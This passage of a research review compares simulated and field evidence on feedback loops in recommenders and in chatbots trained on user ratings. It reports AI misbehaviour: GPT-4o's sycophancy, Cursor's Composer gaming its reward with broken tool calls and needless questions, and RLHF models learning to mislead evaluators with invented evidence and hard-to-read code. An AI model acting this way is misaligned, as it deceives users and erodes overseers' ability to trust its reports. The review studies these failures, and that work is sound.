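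This experiment comes closer to a feedback loop than the other political experiments. The algorithm changed whom people followed, and those choices continued to affect what they saw. A simulator that resets its users whenever the recommender changes would miss this effect. But the experiment did not compare versions of the algorithm retrained on the two groups, so it doesn't show how X's model would drift.

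### Experiments on what people buy and play

Most simulations of recommender loops predict what people consume, so experiments on shopping and listening are a closer comparison than experiments on political attitudes. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* cites field studies with opposing results.

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2018) analysed a randomised experiment at a large online retailer. Recommendations based on what other customers had bought or viewed made total sales less diverse than they were without recommendations. Individual customers' purchases did not always become less diverse, and could become more diverse, because people discovered products that were new to them but already popular with others. This matches the pattern in the simulated Amazon data.

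*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite pattern among about 900,000 Spotify users. One group received podcast recommendations based on their music listening, and the other received podcasts popular with people of a similar age and background. The music-based recommendations increased podcast streams by 28.9%. They reduced the diversity of each person's podcasts by 11.5% but increased the diversity of all podcasts streamed by 6.0%.

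The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because their control groups differed. The retailer's control group saw no recommendations, while Spotify's saw popular podcasts, which already concentrate listening. Personal recommendations could spread listening across more podcasts than popular recommendations do, yet still concentrate it more than no recommendations would. Similarly, a simulated recommender can appear to increase or reduce diversity depending on what it replaces.

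Both experiments compared recommendation methods, but neither measured how the difference between the methods changed over successive rounds of retraining. They can support a simulation's predictions about the immediate effects of recommendations, but not about how those effects change over time.

### Why A/B tests blur a feedback loop

An A/B test gives random groups of users different versions of a recommender. If both versions retrain on records pooled from all users, each learns from behaviour that the other has influenced, so even a long test may not reveal how either version would drift on its own.

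Suppose hits make up 50% of plays on a music service. Version A of its recommender shows hits ten percentage points more often than they occur in its training data, and version B shows them as often as they occur. Listeners play whatever they are shown, and after each round both versions retrain on the latest plays. In the A/B test, half the listeners get each version.

| Share of plays that are hits | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
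|---|---|---|---|
| A on its own | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| B on its own | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A in the A/B test | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| B in the A/B test | 50% | 55% | 60% |

After the first round of the test, the pooled data contain 55% hits. Version A adds ten points and shows 65%, while version B shows 55%, so the test makes B drift too. The difference between them stays at ten points in every round, and the company sees no sign that A is drifting away from B. On separate services, the difference would reach 30 points by the third round, so the test understates A's drift.

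Giving version A to a small group makes its drift even harder to see. If only 1% of listeners get A, nearly all the training data come from version B, so A stays at about 60% hits and begins to drift only when the company releases it to everyone.

A cleaner test would train each version only on its own users' records. Each version would then have less data to learn from, so the company should give both the same number of users. Even this test can't fully separate the versions, because musicians may respond to version A by making more songs that sound like hits, and those songs would also reach version B's listeners.

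Chaney and colleagues describe a related problem with recorded data. Testing a new recommender on an old one's records favours recommenders similar to the old one. Their example is MovieLens, a film site whose recommendations influenced the ratings in its public data sets. Agent4Rec and SimUSER both build simulated users from those ratings, so the users' tastes partly reflect what MovieLens recommended.

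### Choosing a recommender with simulated users

SimUSER provides the best case for the practical value of simulated users. It gives each user an inferred age, occupation and personality, a memory of past ratings, and descriptions of the items' pictures. The users can open an item, turn the page or leave. Given a list of films, half of which their real counterparts had watched, they were right about which ones 79% of the time, compared with 69% for Agent4Rec's users.

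Bougie and Watanabe then tested SimUSER on 55 past A/B tests of food recommendations, whose main measure was how many pages people visited. SimUSER's predictions correlated more closely with the real results than those of Agent4Rec or another simulator, RecAgent. They also used SimUSER to choose a recommender's settings, and report that this improved engagement among real users.

| Settings chosen by | Share of items viewed | Pages visited | Satisfaction |
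|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 52.1% | 3.21 | 3.82 |
| Standard test on recorded data | 53.5% | 3.26 | 3.86 |
| SimUSER | 56.1% | 3.87 | 4.09 |

Settings chosen with SimUSER increased the number of pages visited by 21% over the existing system, compared with 2% for settings chosen with a standard test. If the result holds, simulated users can help a company choose between recommenders.

The description of this test leaves some doubt about what the figures represent. The paper doesn't report the test's duration, number of users or margin of error. The measures are the same ones the paper collects from simulated users elsewhere. One of them is a satisfaction score that simulated users give in an interview when they leave, and the paper doesn't explain how the food service measured satisfaction. The existing system's scores on all five reported measures are also within 1.5% of the scores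 from simulated film viewers using a different recommender. That may be a coincidence, but a clearly described live test would make the result much more convincing.

Even if the improvement is real, it shows only that the simulator can choose good settings for one version of a recommender, not that it can predict what happens after that version retrains on its users' behaviour. The test didn't measure diversity either. People might visit more pages because the recommendations are better, or because the recommender shows them more of what already holds their attention, which could narrow their feeds over time. If any of the 55 A/B tests pooled their training data, the benchmark would include the same blurring, so a simulator could match the results and still miss the drift.

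Another experiment with SimUSER tested something closer to drift. Bougie and Watanabe showed 50 simulated users only action and horror films and had them rate 500 random films along the way. After more than 20 pages, the users tended to rate action and horror films higher and most very different genres lower. They interpret this as the exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see often, but say that it needs validation on other data.

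The size of this effect matters a great deal in a loop because, if tastes move towards whatever the recommender shows, each round of retraining pushes the feed further in the same direction. Language models may exaggerate the effect because a memory full of action films makes that genre more prominent in the prompt. Real viewers might instead get bored, or deliberately skip films to change what comes next. A field experiment could measure the effect by varying how often people see a genre and asking them to rate films outside the feed.

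### Predictions and field findings compared

| Prediction from simulation | Closest field finding | How comparable they are |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining makes users more alike than a single round of training (Chaney and colleagues) | None of the field experiments above compared the two | Not tested |
| Exposure concentrates on fewer products over 15 rounds (Yang and colleagues) | Recommendations made a retailer's total sales less diverse, while personalised podcasts made total listening on Spotify more diverse than popular ones did | Partly comparable: similar outcomes, but no comparison across rounds of retraining |
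| Following recommendations makes individual consumption more even, and often makes total sales more concentrated (*The Diversity Paradox revisited*) | The retailer's customers sometimes showed this pattern, while Spotify listeners showed the reverse | Partly comparable: different measures of diversity and different control groups |
| Feeds narrow to what users already like (Agent4Rec) | Slanted recommendations changed what people watched on a copy of YouTube, with no detectable polarising effect on attitudes | Weakly comparable: fixed recommendations and sessions of under half an hour |
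| Settings chosen with simulated users increase engagement (Bougie and Watanabe) | A reported 21% increase in pages visited | Directly comparable for immediate engagement, but not for drift |

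## What happened when chatbots were trained on real users' feedback

There is much less field evidence about chatbots than about recommenders, and most of it comes from companies that train on live feedback. OpenAI and Cursor have both described training that went wrong. Experiments with people, along with ratings from real conversations, help explain why users reward some behaviour that companies later have to remove.

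### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could tell from early usage that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

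The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher training data and changes to memory, which lets the chatbot draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI had already been using user ratings as one of its training signals, according to its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The two accounts differ in how much they blame user feedback. In the first, OpenAI says it "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, published on 2 May, is more cautious. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed, and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thinks the thumbs reward probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. But it doesn't report retraining the model without that reward, which would have shown how much of the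 sycophancy came from users' ratings.

Changes that look harmless separately can cause a problem together. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.4 points below an honest one under the old mix of rewards, and each of three changes raises its relative score by 0.15. Any one change leaves the flattering reply 0.25 points behind, so training still favours honesty, but all three together put it 0.05 points ahead. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and each of the changes it actually combined had looked beneficial.

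OpenAI also tested the combined model with offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

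The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it partly measured what the model had learned to maximise. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between two replies, and usage. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well on ratings and preferences, and perhaps on usage too. A perfect simulation of these users would have given the same misleading result, so accurate simulated ratings can predict that a model will be popular without showing that it has become worse.

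The episode covers only one step of a feedback loop. OpenAI withdrew the model within days and doesn't report training a successor on the ratings that model received. OpenAI also published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, so researchers can't check whether a simulation correctly predicts the size of the change.

### What Cursor's coding assistant learned

Cursor trains Composer over many more rounds. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues explained that they keep the training cycle to about five hours so that the data come from the current model or one very close to it. They warn that training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

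An A/B test of Composer 1.5 found modest improvements:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Assistant's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Cursor doesn't report the number of users or the margins of error. The first two measures are close to what the company trains on, as was the case at OpenAI. A faster assistant might also annoy people less even if its code were no better.

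Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the requests it writes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so those examples never counted against Composer. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, probably because training discouraged other failures but not these. Cursor solved the problem by including invalid calls as negative examples.

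The second problem was that Composer asked needless clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking about them. To see why this can look like progress, suppose programmers make 80 routine requests, where 95% of edits stay in the code, and 20 risky ones, where 50% stay.

| | Edits made | Edits that stay | Share that stay |
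|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant attempts everything | 100 | 86 | 86% |
| Assistant asks questions about risky requests | 80 | 76 | 95% |

The success rate rises by nine percentage points, but programmers get ten fewer useful edits. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing much less often and changed the reward. Cursor's chart of the editing rate over time is a rare public record of drift in a system that learns from live users.

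### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model can cheat a simulated environment and get a higher score, whereas real users with work to do are less forgiving. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model, and each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report". This is a reasonable argument for learning from real users, but the two failures don't support it very well. Cursor caught the needless questions by monitoring the editing rate, and doesn't say that users' complaints exposed either problem.

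The argument also depends on users noticing when something is wrong. Programmers can do this more easily than most users, because bad code often fails as soon as someone runs it. But Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit with a security flaw that nobody finds for three months would count as a success. The people harmed by the flaw may be the software's customers, who may never have used Cursor.

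Three groups have even less protection when a chatbot gives personal advice or does a task out of the user's sight. The first is users who can't check what the chatbot did, like the simulated customers in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues. The second is users who are harmed by a reply they enjoy. The third is people outside the conversation, such as a user's partner, who never get to rate it.

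### Evaluators who can't check the answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people who could check a model's answers but had little time to do so. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually comes from paid evaluators. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. The study compared two small models before and after RLHF.

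The training used automatic rewards designed to imitate human judgments. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot replies and the other on human evaluations of similar answers. For programming, they had noticed that people relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest ones.

| Task and reward | Change in evaluators' approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
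|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, evaluations of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely improved. On the reading task, the models learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and more consistent arguments. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read, and its incorrect programs could pass every test the evaluators wrote.

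The programming reward was in effect a very simple simulated evaluator. Its judgments had a correlation of 0.59 with people's, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people. The model's programs exploited a weakness in the reward that people shared, so the same programs fooled people too. A simulator can therefore be better at predicting what will happen with people if it shares their errors. If a flaw exists only in the simulator, the model would learn tricks that don't work on anyone else.

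In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll (who also co-led the 2024 manipulation study) later described serious problems in the experiment's code. They report that the code cut the passages in the reading task so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were given none of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

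Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used general preferences. They used a newer model that could read full passages, and also gave the passages to the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it stayed near 50%. They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the other two versions. Length limits also affected the programming task, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect there.

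Wen and colleagues reply, in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong (*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*), that many companies also shorten long inputs and that real evaluators often lack time to check a long source. Their reply is a better defense of using a reward model with limited information than of asking a model questions it can't answer. The reading results are weak evidence about ordinary training, but they suggest what can happen when a model can't earn approval honestly. The programming results are better evidence that training can unintentionally teach a model to mislead people.

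### Users who like the harmful reply

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 2,405 Americans took part in three experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

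People who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's replies about half a point higher on a seven-point scale, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Many participants described sycophantic chatbots as objective, fair or honest, so these users are unlikely to report sycophancy as a fault.

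In the experiments where people imagined a conflict and wrote to the other person involved, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical chatbot reply, compared with 50% after an endorsing one. The other person did not rate the replies, so training a chatbot on its users' satisfaction would not account for apologies that person never received.

The preference for endorsement held across age, sex, personality and familiarity with AI, but Williams and colleagues' simulations divided people into a gameable minority and everybody else. If most people are somewhat gameable when they want to feel in the right, a chatbot can earn better ratings by siding with nearly everyone, without having to identify a vulnerable minority.

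But the experiment doesn't show that people prefer endorsement to every alternative. Cheng and colleagues (2025 preprint) told the critical chatbot to treat users' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may prefer endorsement to condemnation and still like tactful, balanced advice best, and training can lead a chatbot to that kind of reply too. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and add that people often took neutral replies as approval.

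Sharma and colleagues used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for potentially harmful patterns. They found that 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by validating what the user already thought, and such conversations usually escalated.

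Users' ratings give a more direct test of the idea that real people expose bad behaviour. In a separate collection of rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that the harm had actually happened:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of ratings that were positive |
|---|---|
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user had made a moral judgment that went against their own values | Well below average |
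| The user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message written by Claude | Well below average |

The last two groups often included expressions of regret, which helps explain the low ratings, whereas someone who believes a false story has nothing to regret yet. Users therefore seem to give harmful conversations low ratings when they recognise the harm, but may give them high ratings when they don't. Even recognised harm can go unrecorded if the user never returns to the conversation.

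These findings are associations, and nobody showed the same users a safer reply for comparison. Harmful patterns became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether this was because of the models, the people giving ratings, or a greater willingness to discuss personal problems, so the trend isn't evidence that training on ratings changed Claude.

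The study also suggests that other training goals can limit the effect of rewarding what users like. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, such as making a personal decision for the user. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and selected among them with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering replies much, whereas raw thumbs ratings might push Claude towards giving more of them.

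### Do chatbots make their users think alike?

A feedback loop could also change what users believe. Qiu, He and colleagues propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that a chatbot learns people's beliefs and repeats them with apparent authority, people become more confident in those beliefs, and the chatbot then learns from them again. Eventually, the whole population may settle on a false belief that new evidence can hardly change.

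In their mathematical model, people estimate an unknown number from their own observations and from a chatbot that combines everybody's estimates. Each person treats the chatbot as an independent source, although its answer already includes what that person told it earlier. The same evidence therefore counts twice, then goes back to the chatbot and counts again. Each trip from the chatbot to its users and back multiplies this recycled confidence by:

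(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

Here N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is how much weight the chatbot gives each user's belief, and λ₂ is how much weight users give the chatbot's. The outcome changes when the factor passes 1. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so recycled confidence fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If both weights are 0.2, the factor is 4, so recycled confidence grows much faster than new observations arrive, and early errors become permanent.

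Having a million users would not necessarily push a real chatbot over this threshold, because the weight given to each user usually shrinks as the number of users grows. The model also leaves out people who check facts elsewhere and chatbots that learn from sources other than their users. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how these factors interact with the loop.

They also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people and an authority that they consulted. The people started with opinions from a Reddit debate forum. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinions and stated a combined view, and the people updated their own. On one topic, the people began in two camps, but nearly all of them held the same view after 200 rounds.

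The simulation made convergence easy because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and used the same small model to play every part. Simulated populations already tend to vary too little. The authority also received people's opinions through its prompt, without being trained on them, so the experiment simulates a conversation loop rather than a retraining loop.

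Qiu and colleagues studied WildChat, a dataset of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. They found that the variety of concepts in people's messages fell suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower. In other cases it increased, perhaps because people had learned to use the chatbot for more things.

The drops are consistent with the hypothesis but have other plausible explanations. The new version might attract different people, or the same people might use it more for one kind of task, such as coding. Messages show what people ask a chatbot to do, not necessarily what they believe. The logs also can't show whether the new version had learned its views from these users. A stronger test would randomly assign people to the old or new version and survey their beliefs before and after several months of use.

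### The simulated predictions compared with real events

| Prediction from simulation | Closest real evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training on user feedback makes a chatbot more sycophantic in general | GPT-4o became more sycophantic after an update that added a thumbs reward, and so did the PRISM-X chatbots trained on people's preferences | Observed, but the size of the effect on a live service is unknown |
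| A chatbot learns to target vulnerable users | Some users reveal that they are vulnerable, and potentially harmful conversations get good ratings (Sharma and colleagues) | Untested |
| A chatbot learns to hide failed tasks | People accepted more wrong answers and faulty programs after training (Wen and colleagues) | Partly observed |
| Standard tests miss the harm | OpenAI's tests looked good before the GPT-4o release, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy | Partly observed |
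| Users' opinions converge | Some GPT releases preceded a fall in the variety of users' messages (Qiu and colleagues) | Partly observed |
| None: the failure comes from how the developer processes feedback | Composer learned to write broken tool calls and ask needless questions | Observed, but not something a user simulator would predict |

The GPT-4o update alone is only partial evidence that training on user feedback increases general sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once. PRISM-X adds a comparison between trained and untrained chatbots that started from the same model. Together, they support the predicted increase in sycophancy.

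Sharma and colleagues found more potentially harmful conversations among vulnerable users, but this may be because those users ask for different things. To test whether training on feedback makes a model target vulnerable users, a developer would have to send the same request with different user profiles to versions of the model from before and after that training. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

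A company is unlikely to notice targeting in its average ratings. If a chatbot begins to manipulate 2% of its users and their approval rises from 60% to 90%, overall approval rises by 0.6 percentage points, which would look like a small improvement.

**Hiding failed tasks.** The simulated booking tool failed every time, and most questions in the reading experiment had become unanswerable, so in both cases the model couldn't earn approval by doing the task well. Composer also learned to write broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, though this avoided a penalty in training and didn't necessarily mislead the programmer. Deception may therefore be most likely when a model is near the limit of its abilities. A company could check this on a live service by comparing what its chatbot tells users with records of which tool calls succeeded. None of these studies reports such a comparison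 across rounds of training.

**Failures in the data pipeline.** Composer could benefit from broken tool calls because Cursor discarded those examples when it turned users' responses into the training data, Dₜ. A more realistic simulated programmer would not have revealed this flaw, because a simulation could have exposed it only by running Cursor's own data processing, including the discard rule.

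Part of the GPT-4o failure also arose after users had given their ratings, when OpenAI combined the reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with its other signals. Williams and colleagues used KTO as a stand-in for the more powerful training methods they expect developers to use. Their simulated chatbots learned from users' ratings without a competing reward, so the experiment couldn't show how much weight a company can give those ratings before its chatbot becomes sycophantic.
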